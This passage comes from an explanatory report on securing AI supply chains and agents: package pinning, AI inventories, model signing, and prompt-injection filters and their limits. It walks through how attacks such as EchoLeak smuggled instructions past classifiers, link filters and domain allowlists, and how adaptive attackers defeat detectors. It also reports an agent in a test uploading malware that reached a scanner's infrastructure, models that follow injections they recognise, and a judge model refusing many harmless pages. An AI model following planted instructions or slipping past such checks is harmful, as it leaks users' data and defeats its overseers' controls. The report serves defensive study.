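Pinning means naming the exact version of a package to install. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* explains that a requirement such as "1.26 or later" would have fetched the malicious release on the evening of 17 November, while a pin to 1.26.0 would not. Pinning also protected LiteLLM's users in March. The pins have to cover the packages that other packages bring in, which programmers usually record in a lockfile. Many companies also run a tool that proposes new versions automatically, and Taylor lists merging such a proposal as one way people could have received the malware.

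Refusing to install any version less than, say, a day old deals with that last problem. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company's scanners detected both malicious releases within three minutes. Endor Labs sells such scanning, but the removal times also suggest that a day is long enough. PyPI removed the `agent-framework` releases within about 45 minutes, and the LiteLLM exposure lasted a little over five hours. A one-day delay would have avoided both. It would still work if everybody adopted it, because the scanners examine new packages whether or not anyone has installed them.

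However, a waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to make exceptions. For skills and tool descriptions, the waiting period has to restart at every update, because the skills that Zenity found would have passed any waiting period counted from the day they first appeared.

An internal mirror is a company's own copy of the registry. If staff approve each version before it enters, the mirror pins versions and delays new ones for the whole company. If it automatically copies whatever appears on PyPI, it can keep distributing a malicious version after PyPI has deleted it. Taylor therefore tells affected companies to search their mirrors and caches as well as their machines.

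Some companies also block the scripts that packages run during installation. This should have stopped the Tensorlake malware, which started from one of these scripts. It wouldn't have helped with `agent-framework`, whose code ran when Python started, or with a Miasma campaign that Microsoft describes, which waited until a program loaded the infected package.

The company deletes a disposable build machine after one job. Deleting the machine removes the `.pth` file, but the stealer needed only seconds, so the insurer would also have to limit what each job can reach. Paulsen recommends credentials that expire within an hour. Blocking outbound connections to unapproved addresses would have kept the stolen data from leaving. On GitHub Actions, a job can request an identity token only if its settings allow it. The insurer could install and test packages in a job without that permission and deploy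 the finished software from a separate job that has it.

Machines that inspect packages need the same precautions. SC Media reports that a malicious package Anthropic's test agent uploaded to PyPI ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which had installed the package to check it. The agent used credentials from the scanner's environment to get into the company's infrastructure.

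Revoking keys is the only one of these controls that helps after they have been stolen. The security company CloudSEK warns that copied credentials can work for weeks or months after a malicious package disappears, Business Standard reports, and this seems to have happened in the June attack on Microsoft. But revoking a stored key doesn't revoke identity tokens that a cloud service has already issued. StepSecurity advises companies to review which build jobs and machines can obtain such tokens, and what the tokens allow.

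Mishcon de Reya advises removing the Tensorlake malware before revoking GitHub tokens, because revoking a token first could trigger the wipe. The insurer should disconnect the affected machine immediately, then replace the keys from a clean machine and rebuild the affected one from scratch. Disconnecting the machine takes minutes, so following this order doesn't justify leaving stolen keys active for days.

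Publishers also need to revoke access quickly. If Microsoft or PyPI had cut off the attacker's publishing access when PyPI removed version 1.26.1, the attacker could not have released version 1.26.2.

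## Inventories, signatures and approval before deployment

When researchers expose a malicious package or model, the insurer first has to find out whether any of its systems use it. The security team can quickly check the claims classifier, the customer assistant and the coding agent because it knows about them. It can't check a fourth system, which a claims manager set up last spring on a company credit card, because it doesn't know the system exists. Security people call systems that staff use or build without approval "shadow AI".

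### Finding the AI

Swanson, the Palo Alto Networks executive who described the fake health-care model, says security chiefs commonly guess that they have 100 to 150 models in use when they actually have tens of thousands. At one large bank, the security team guessed hundreds, then messaged the AI team and learned of about 93,000. Swanson has a commercial interest in this gap, having founded Protect AI, a company that scans models for threats. Palo Alto Networks bought it in 2025 and now sells its products. Swanson also doesn't explain what counts as one model. A bank that retrains 300 models every week and counts each version would add over 15,000 a year. The bank example is therefore stronger evidence of a gap between its two teams' counts than of how many models a typical company runs.

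Vendor surveys also suggest that companies lose track of their AI, though there seems to be no independent count. VentureBeat reports that the software company Harness surveyed 500 security practitioners in four countries, and 62% had no way to tell where their organisation used large language models. In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, shadow AI accounted for one in five reported breaches, and these cost $670,000 more than comparable ones. The AI itself may not have caused the extra cost, since a company that loses track of its AI may be slow to handle any breach.

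No single search finds all of a company's AI. For AI that the company builds, Swanson recommends starting with object storage, the cloud service that holds large files such as model weights. Searching source code for model names and loading functions can find systems whose weights are stored elsewhere. The company also has to search its container images, the sealed bundles in which programmers ship software to servers. Nguyen and colleagues traced one flagged model to 449 code repositories, five of which shipped production images containing the model.

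Companies can find the online AI services their staff use by checking bills and network logs. VentureBeat suggests looking for charges from services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, downloads from Hugging Face, and API keys for model providers in environment variables. Browser records show which chatbots people open, and device records show what they run on their laptops, such as coding agents and their tool servers.

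Agents inside purchased software are harder to find. If the insurer's sales team switches on an agent in Salesforce, the agent runs on Salesforce's servers, and its cost may be part of an existing subscription. The insurer has no file to search for, so an administrator must get a list of agents from each supplier, by hand or through a product that connects to the supplier's system. Swanson, whose employer sells such products, considers these agents the biggest blind spot of 2026.

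The first inventory can be a spreadsheet. VentureBeat proposes columns for each model's name, owner, location and source, the sensitivity of its data, and the date someone last checked the entry.

### What an AI bill of materials records

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in the model the insurer used to build its claims classifier. A spreadsheet helps only if someone recorded the base model and its version. An AI bill of materials stores these details in fields that a program can search.

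The security foundation OWASP maintains CycloneDX, a popular format for these documents. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends recording a model's identity, licence, datasets, training settings, test results and intended uses. It also covers the software around the model, including the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and any prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds a user's input. A shortened entry for the insurer's classifier might look like this:

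```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "claims-classifier",
      "version": "2026-11-02",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f3a..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "example-lab/text-base",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/text-base@4c1d..."
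        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "classification",
          "datasets": [{ "type": "dataset", "name": "Claims 2019-2025" }]
        }
      },
      "properties": [{ "name": "insurer:owner", "value": "Head of claims data" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The `ancestors` field names the base model, and the characters after the @ sign identify its exact version. If that version turns out to have a backdoor, the insurer can search its entries for the identifier and find every model built on it. The `hashes` field ties the entry to one specific file, and `properties` holds fields the insurer defined itself, in this case the owner.

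An entry like this is only as reliable as the person or tool that wrote it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, point out that nothing stops a publisher from lying in a model card, the description that accompanies a model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an OWASP tool that generates entries from a model's public page on Hugging Face. The tool saves typing, but it can't list a dataset that the publisher never mentioned, and it copies any false information the publisher put on the page.

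Different tools produce different inventories even for ordinary software. VentureBeat cites an exercise at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that compared 243 bills of materials for the same software, generated by 21 vendors' tools. The number of components listed varied significantly.

### CycloneDX and SPDX in 2026

The main alternative to CycloneDX is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) dates SPDX to 2010 and CycloneDX to 2017, and describes CycloneDX as more security-focused. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) found that the two have comparable core capabilities and that companies usually choose between them based on their own priorities.

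| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI | Since version 1.5 | Since version 3.0, released in April 2024 |
| Formal standard | ECMA-424, whose December 2025 edition covers version 1.7 and includes machine learning models | ISO/IEC 5962:2021, which predates the AI fields |
| Next version | 2.0, due in autumn 2026 | 3.1, with a first release candidate in January 2026 |
| Main additions | Threat models, privacy records, and the permitted and observed behaviour of agents | Profiles for safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations, and updated AI and dataset profiles |

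*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents the new SPDX as a "knowledge graph" of a whole supply chain, with 76 types of relationship between items, up from 59. CycloneDX 2.0 seems more useful for a company with agents. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, a document can list the tools an agent may call and the points where a person must approve its actions, alongside a record of what it did. OWASP expected formal approval of version 2.0 in December 2026, so software that supports it may take a while to appear. The insurer would probably lose little by choosing whichever format its suppliers already send.

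Governments have begun to specify what the documents should contain. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes voluntary guidance for AI systems from the G7 countries and the European Union. Separate guidance from CISA and 17 other organisations covers all software, including AI, and raises the minimum number of fields from seven to 17. The new fields include component hashes, signatures and a record of how the document was generated. A buyer can ask for all 17 fields and still be unable to tell that a component is missing, a weakness identified in TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

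### Keeping the inventory current

Critics often say inventories are out of date by the time anyone reads them. According to VentureBeat, this problem is worse for AI than for ordinary software, whose components are usually fixed when it is built. A model server may download its weights each time it starts, and a team may retrain a model or attach a new adapter without recording the change. *AIBoMGen* (2026) identifies manual upkeep as a significant barrier to keeping bills of materials at all.

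The program that trains the insurer's classifier can write the inventory entry automatically at the end of each run, since it already has the base model, the dataset and the settings. The serving software can then record the hash of every file it loads, including adapters. Comparing the two records reveals any file that the server loaded but no training run produced, which is either an undocumented change or an attack.

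Automatic records work less well for the customer assistant, because the insurer can't hash a model that runs on another company's servers. It can only record the name and version the provider reports. VentureBeat recommends using contract renewals to negotiate for more, including disclosure of where training data came from, clear version numbers and a deadline for reporting incidents.

An up-to-date inventory shortens the search after someone discovers a bad model, from weeks to what VentureBeat says can be hours, but it still doesn't block anything.

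### How model signing works

A hash on a model's download page is weak protection against an attacker who controls the page, since they can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature is harder to fake because the publisher creates it with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key.

Signing a model starts with hashing every file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that lists these hashes in a single manifest, covering the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any other files. For speed, the signing tool can split a large file into pieces C₁ to Cₙ, hash them in parallel, and then hash the joined results: H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)).

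The publisher then signs the whole manifest, so changing any listed file invalidates the signature. Some publishers sign only the weights, which leaves prompt templates unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through these templates. Signing the complete release, and checking all of it when the model runs, blocks the attack.

The next step is to tie the key to an identity. A company can use its own certificates for this, but it then has to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, the publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate linking the public key to that login, typically valid for only 10 minutes. The publisher signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature in a public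 log that nobody can edit without being detected. The publisher can then discard the private key, so nobody can steal it later.

Anyone can read the log, so publishers can check it for signatures they didn't make. Customers can also use it to confirm that everyone is getting the same version, which guards against a hub that sends a doctored model to one target.

Finally, the insurer verifies the signature. Its software checks the certificate and the log entry, recalculates the hashes of its copy of the files, and compares them with the manifest. The insurer also has to specify whose signature it expects, because an attacker can make a valid signature under another name. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models, for example, require the user to enter a particular IBM account and login service. If a stranger had taken over the base model's abandoned name on Hugging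 Face, this check would fail, because the stranger couldn't sign as the original publisher.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also supports signing early, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication.

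Most of the time needed to sign or verify a model is spent hashing its files. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about 1.5 seconds. A 405-billion-parameter version took 32 minutes, partly because its files didn't fit in the server's memory. Verification requires hashing the files again, but the remaining steps take only about 6 milliseconds. A company might therefore notice the delay with the very largest models but not with a claims classifier.

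### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that signing alone provides no information about what a model does or how it was made. If the fraud ring published a backdoored base model and signed it under its own name, the signature would still be valid.

A thief may also be able to sign as an honest publisher. Researchers once found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could make signing easier by acting as the login provider, but then someone who took over a hub account might be able to upload and sign a model. The real owner could find evidence of this in the public log, though perhaps only after customers had loaded the model.

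CoSAI wants publishers to sign other claims too, such as which process and data produced a model or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, so customers can stop trusting a publisher whose claim proves false, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. For stronger evidence about training data, Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a developer publish a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. The developer could later prove that a particular record was or wasn't in the committed set. Proving that a large model came from a given training run, without revealing the data, still takes too much computation to be practical.

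A company may run a different model from the one the publisher signed. Many people use quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Someone other than the original publisher usually makes the quantised file, and the original signature doesn't cover it. Whoever makes the file can sign it, but their signature doesn't show that it is a faithful copy of the original.

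To prove that a converted model file came from its claimed source, someone else would have to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF model repositories and found that none recorded enough information to do this. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings that can change the output. Many of the files may still be reproducible. When Liu and Tsai supplied two kinds of missing detail for four repositories, they recreated seven of eight files exactly.

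The insurer could avoid the problem by verifying the original model and quantising it in-house. It should still test the quantised file, because an attacker can design a model that becomes harmful only after it is quantised.

### The approval gate

Few companies seem to check signatures routinely. Fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used the hub's older signing system, according to research that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that customers still have to set up verification by hand. An approval gate makes verification compulsory, along with the other checks a model must pass before it can run.

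| Check | What a pass shows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The insurer chose this publisher and this exact version | The publisher is dishonest |
| Signature | The expected publisher signed these files, and nobody has changed them | The files were harmful when the publisher signed them |
| Scan | The scanner found no code that it recognises as dangerous | A new way of hiding code, or a backdoor in the weights |
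| Behavioural test | The model behaved acceptably on the inputs that testers tried | A trigger that nobody tried |
| Named owner | Someone accepted the remaining risk for a stated purpose | The owner misjudged the risk |

Loading a model file can run code, so the insurer should check the source and signature first, then scan the files, and only then load the model on an isolated machine for testing. Each check can also have fixed rules, such as CoSAI's example of a policy that rejects pickle files regardless of who signed them. The owner makes the final decision after seeing the results, and VentureBeat recommends recording who approved the model and why.

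Fine-tuning creates a new model, so the insurer has to repeat the approval process for the finished classifier. As the classifier's publisher, the insurer should also sign it as soon as training ends. The server that runs the classifier can then refuse any model without the insurer's signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes an existing tool that does this on Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, by adding a signature check before the model starts. The insurer would also have to revoke its approval if someone later found a fault, because the old signature stays valid.

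The customer assistant needs a different approval process because the insurer has no model files to scan or verify. The insurer can still check the provider's contract, test the assistant's behaviour and name an owner. It should repeat the tests whenever the provider announces a new version or the insurer adds a tool.

An approval gate that covers only "production" systems misses experiments that use real data. Swanson recalls a meeting at a large software company where the AI researchers got up to leave, explaining that they only ran experiments. The company's security staff questioned them and learned that the researchers were downloading outside models, training them on customer data and running them in the company's cloud. The insurer should therefore put an outside model through the gate before giving it access to real claims or working credentials, even for an experiment.

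## Prompt injection and the filters meant to stop it

The insurer can test its customer assistant before launch, but not on the plumbers' reports it will read next month, any of which could contain an instruction aimed at the model. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still the top risk on OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications. A common defence is a filter, which is a classifier or rule that inspects the text entering or leaving a model. Vendors often call it a guardrail.

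### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files, much as the insurer's assistant searches its document store. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack from start to finish.

The email in the employee's mailbox contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents, and all of this text went into the prompt. The model followed the email's instructions, took sensitive details from the other documents and put them into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's chat window automatically tried to load the image, and that request sent the details to the attacker. Security researchers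 call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything, although the employee did have to ask Copilot a question.

The attack got past three safeguards. Microsoft's classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. An output filter removed links to outside websites but missed one way of writing them. The chat window could load images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request. The link filter and the list of domains were fixed rules, so Microsoft could close the gaps once it knew about them. The classifier's mistake is harder to correct because a harmless email can have very similar wording.

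Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts in certain contexts. Excluding outside messages is the stronger protection, because an email that never enters the prompt can't influence the model, but it also makes the assistant less useful. For example, the insurer's assistant could hardly explain a decision about water damage without the plumber's report.

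Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. That seems too strong, because EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration and *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. In both cases, an email made Copilot collect private data and put it into a link, but only the earlier attack required the user to click the link.

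A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent itself visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. A company monitoring its own computers and browsers might therefore have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

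### Injections that stay in memory

Some assistants save notes after a conversation and add the relevant ones to later prompts. Suppose a hostile repair report makes the insurer's assistant save a false note about where to send a customer's documents. A month later the customer asks about another claim, and the application retrieves the note. The report is no longer in the prompt, so the note looks like the assistant's own record. The note remains even if the insurer finds and deletes the report.

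Chu cites an experiment called MINJA in which an attacker who could only send queries to an agent planted malicious records in its memory 98.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether a later session retrieves the record and acts on it, which the attack also requires. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that span several sessions, so there is little evidence of how well filters stop them. The insurer could at least record the source of every note, so that staff could delete all the notes that came from a bad report. It could also filter notes each time the application retrieves them, because the filter may have improved since the assistant saved them.

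### How a filter works

An inline filter sits between the application and the model, so text has to pass through it to reach the model. For the insurer's assistant, it would check the customer's message, each passage the search returns and each tool result.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for agents that read web pages and a set of pages to test it on. The researchers, most of them at the AI search company Perplexity, collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They placed each injection in a rewritten version of its page and kept a clean copy for comparison. Of the 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 contain these real injections, and the rest come from an earlier benchmark.

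The BrowseSafe-Guard filter is a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters that outputs a score instead of text. It splits each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and scores each window. The score of page x is the highest score f(w) of any window w: s(x) = max f(w). Using the highest score instead of the average prevents harmless text on a long page from masking one hostile paragraph, but it also gives long pages more chances to set off a false alarm.

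The filter flags a page if its score is above a threshold, which the developers choose using a separate set of examples. When BrowseSafe-Guard read pages as Markdown, a plain-text format, it caught about 94% of attacks at its normal threshold and wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean pages. A higher threshold reduced the false alarms to 0.9%, but the filter caught only about 84% of attacks. Anthropic made the opposite trade-off with the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse, giving them a wider safety margin than the classifiers for earlier models and accepting that they would block more harmless requests.

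Detection also depends on the format of the text. Chen and colleagues gave detectors the same pages in three text formats. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 74% of attacks in its best format and 88% when a flag in any of the three counted as a detection. A company should therefore test a filter on text in the format its own application produces.

An output filter checks the model's answer before the customer sees it or a tool sends it anywhere. Its data-leak rules can look for card numbers, confidential labels or links to unapproved websites. The insurer could also block any answer containing a claim number that doesn't belong to the customer in the chat. This rule doesn't depend on detecting a hostile document, so clever wording in the document doesn't affect it. But it wouldn't catch an answer that described someone else's claim without giving the number. The safest rule for links may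 be to display none, as Amazon chose to do in Amazon Q for Business after researchers found a similar leak there.

### Small classifiers and model judges

Many filters are small classifiers trained only to detect prompt injection. *PVDetector* (2026) describes several, including Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter model that sorts text into two classes. The alternative is a model judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the text with a written policy and decides whether the text breaks it. A company can change a judge's policy in minutes, whereas a classifier may need new training data.

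Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with 16 other models on 9,175 pairs of pages. The table shows some of the results for Markdown. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures and false-positive rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, normal threshold | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 84% | 0.9% |
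| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 68.7% |

Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, which probably explains many of the judges' false alarms. The policy told the judges to treat legitimate content as safe unless they saw clear malicious intent, but most still flagged many clean pages. Claude Fable 5.1 instead refused to assess 25% to 30% of pages, including many clean ones, so a company using it as a judge would need a rule for handling refusals.

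The small classifier had an advantage, since its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, while the judges had only the written policy. It might do worse on the insurer's repair reports. But its lower cost doesn't depend on the test pages. BrowseSafe-Guard took between 81 and 213 milliseconds per page, depending on the format, and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. The leading general models were slower and cost between about $19 and $181 for the same number. In the SilentCall experiments, a language model took around 1.2 seconds to judge each tool call.

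A model that can recognise injections may still follow them, so a separate check can help even if the judge is the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack when asked to classify the page. Claude Sonnet 5 both recognised and followed the injection on about a fifth of pages.

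### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the insurer's assistant handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would catch 95 attacks and miss five. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be actual attacks.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When attacks are this rare, improving detection hardly raises this share. Even if a filter caught all 100 attacks, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless requests. BrowseSafe-Guard's lowest false-positive rate in any format was 0.83%, or about one in 120.

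Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they collected their pages. A classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had picked out about 1.09 million different pages. Three large models then voted on each page and found a working instruction to an agent in only 5.3% of them. The classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if it caught every real injection, only about one in ten of its flags was correct.

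Reviewing the 10,094 alarms at two minutes each would take the insurer's staff about 336 hours. Blocking every flagged request would avoid that work, but customers would have legitimate requests refused when the filter flagged them by mistake. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent completed 97.9% of ordinary tasks without BrowseSafe-Guard and 91.2% with the filter in front of it.

Sending only the flagged requests to a model judge is cheaper. At the prices above, judging 10,094 requests would cost roughly $190 to $1,800, compared with $19,000 to $181,000 for all one million. If the judge caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless requests, it would flag about 92 attacks and 1,500 harmless requests. About 6% of alarms would then be real, up from about 1%. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but both may well misclassify the same page.

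### Attackers who adapt

A 95% detection rate is usually measured on attacks written before the test began, but a real attacker can change the text and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who did this. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used programs that proposed an attack, tried it on the defended system and used the result to propose a better one. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

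Four of the defences were filters. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. These figures are close to a worst case because the attack program had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally doesn't. But human testers also beat the filters. On a selection of scenarios and defences, they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for the automated search. Marking or restating trusted text in the prompt, a defence that developers often use alongside filters, did no better. Two versions let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.

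Models have improved since then. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a model's vulnerability can depend on the setting in which it is used.

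*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November, is the newest test of current models. By that autumn, fewer than 1% of attacks from an earlier human competition worked on recent Gemini models. The researchers therefore built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. To succeed, the agents had to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

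Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest target, resisted in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in one each. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 tries in all 100 scenarios when the attackers were weaker Gemini models, but in only 87 when the attacker was another copy of itself. A model that passes today's tests could therefore fail against stronger attackers later, even if the model hasn't changed.

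These results may overstate the danger of theft. Most of the unwanted tool calls were harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure, so a model's caution about dangerous actions did little to prevent them. Chen and colleagues found that harmful goals can be harder for attackers to achieve. Their adaptive attacks changed Claude Sonnet 5's answers in 41% of the relevant tasks but made it take an unwanted action in only 8%.

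Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's external filters for the main tests. In a smaller test with the filters on, a modified version of their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That test used different scenarios and a weaker attacker, so it doesn't show how much the filters helped.

Chen and colleagues measured a filter's contribution more directly by attacking Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on the same 1,024 tasks with and without BrowseSafe-Guard. The first attempt used an injection as the researchers had found it, and later attempts adapted it.

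| Attempts allowed | Tasks attacked successfully without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

The filter blocked 94.5% of the pages with their original injections, but this is weak evidence about the later attempts. Nearly all the successful attacks on the protected agent used pages that the filter had let through.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, gave their attacker much less help. The attacker had six rounds to improve each injection and learned only how often it worked. Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% of the adapted attacks succeeded, so a stronger model can make up for some of a filter's failures. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also reduced the agents' success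 on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

The user's request also made a large difference. With PIGuard in front of GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to a document, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. A hostile item can look like any other item on such a list, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may miss it. The insurer would therefore be safer if its staff asked the assistant to summarise a repairer's report rather than do whatever the report required.

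### Whether filters are worth having

Critics of filters argue that a determined attacker will get through, so a company shouldn't rely on filters to protect anything valuable. Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, blames data leaks of this kind on a combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. He had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. If he is right, the dependable remedy is to remove one of the three, whereas a filter only makes hostile text less likely to reach the system. Nasr and colleagues add that their attacks also got past combinations of several filters.

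The attacks that filters miss work about as often as the ones they catch. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared the two groups for two detectors in commercial use. The missed attacks worked 39% to 44% of the time, and the caught ones 37% to 46%. The detectors missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked.

Defenders of filters reply that most attackers are not so determined. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling detectors limited but useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard's results also support the argument, since it blocked nearly all the injections that Chen and colleagues found on real websites. But even without a filter, those injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven agents. A filter may therefore stop more than half of the ordinary attacks that would succeed against a good model and still prevent only a few successes per hundred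 attempts.

Filters can also alert a company to an attack. The adaptive tests don't measure this benefit because they let the attacker fail dozens of times without consequence. A repairer who sent the insurer 30 slightly different hostile reports would probably set off several alarms, and the insurer could stop accepting that repairer's documents. A single alarm is weak evidence when fewer than one in a hundred is real, but several from the same sender are much stronger evidence. The insurer may get no warning if the attacker has practised elsewhere, since anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test a document against it in private.

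On balance, a small classifier seems worth using for the insurer, provided that a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a rejected claim. The insurer still shouldn't give the assistant any access that the insurer would consider unsafe without the filter. Limits on the agent's tools have done better than filters in adaptive tests so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 2.6% of attacks succeeded against Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, but it tried only one handwritten adaptive attack. With Ma and colleagues' automated attacker, the rate on GPT-4o-mini was 7.7% for Progent and 28% for PIGuard.

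## Limits on what an agent can do

Suppose a stranger's instructions in a repairer's report get past the filter, and the insurer's assistant follows them. If the assistant can't open other customers' claim files, it still can't leak them. Controls like this are enforced outside the model, so they don't depend on its judgement.

Security guidance increasingly advises companies to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", as Steve Wilson put it when the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new version of the list he founded, which ranks risks for language-model applications. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more tools or freedom than its task requires, now ranks third on the list. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says it is the risk on which expert opinion and incident records agree most clearly.

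### Identities and permissions

The insurer's coding agent runs under the login of whichever programmer started it. If it deletes a database, the logs show only that the programmer's account did so. The security team also can't cut off the agent without locking out the programmer. A separate account for each agent solves both problems.

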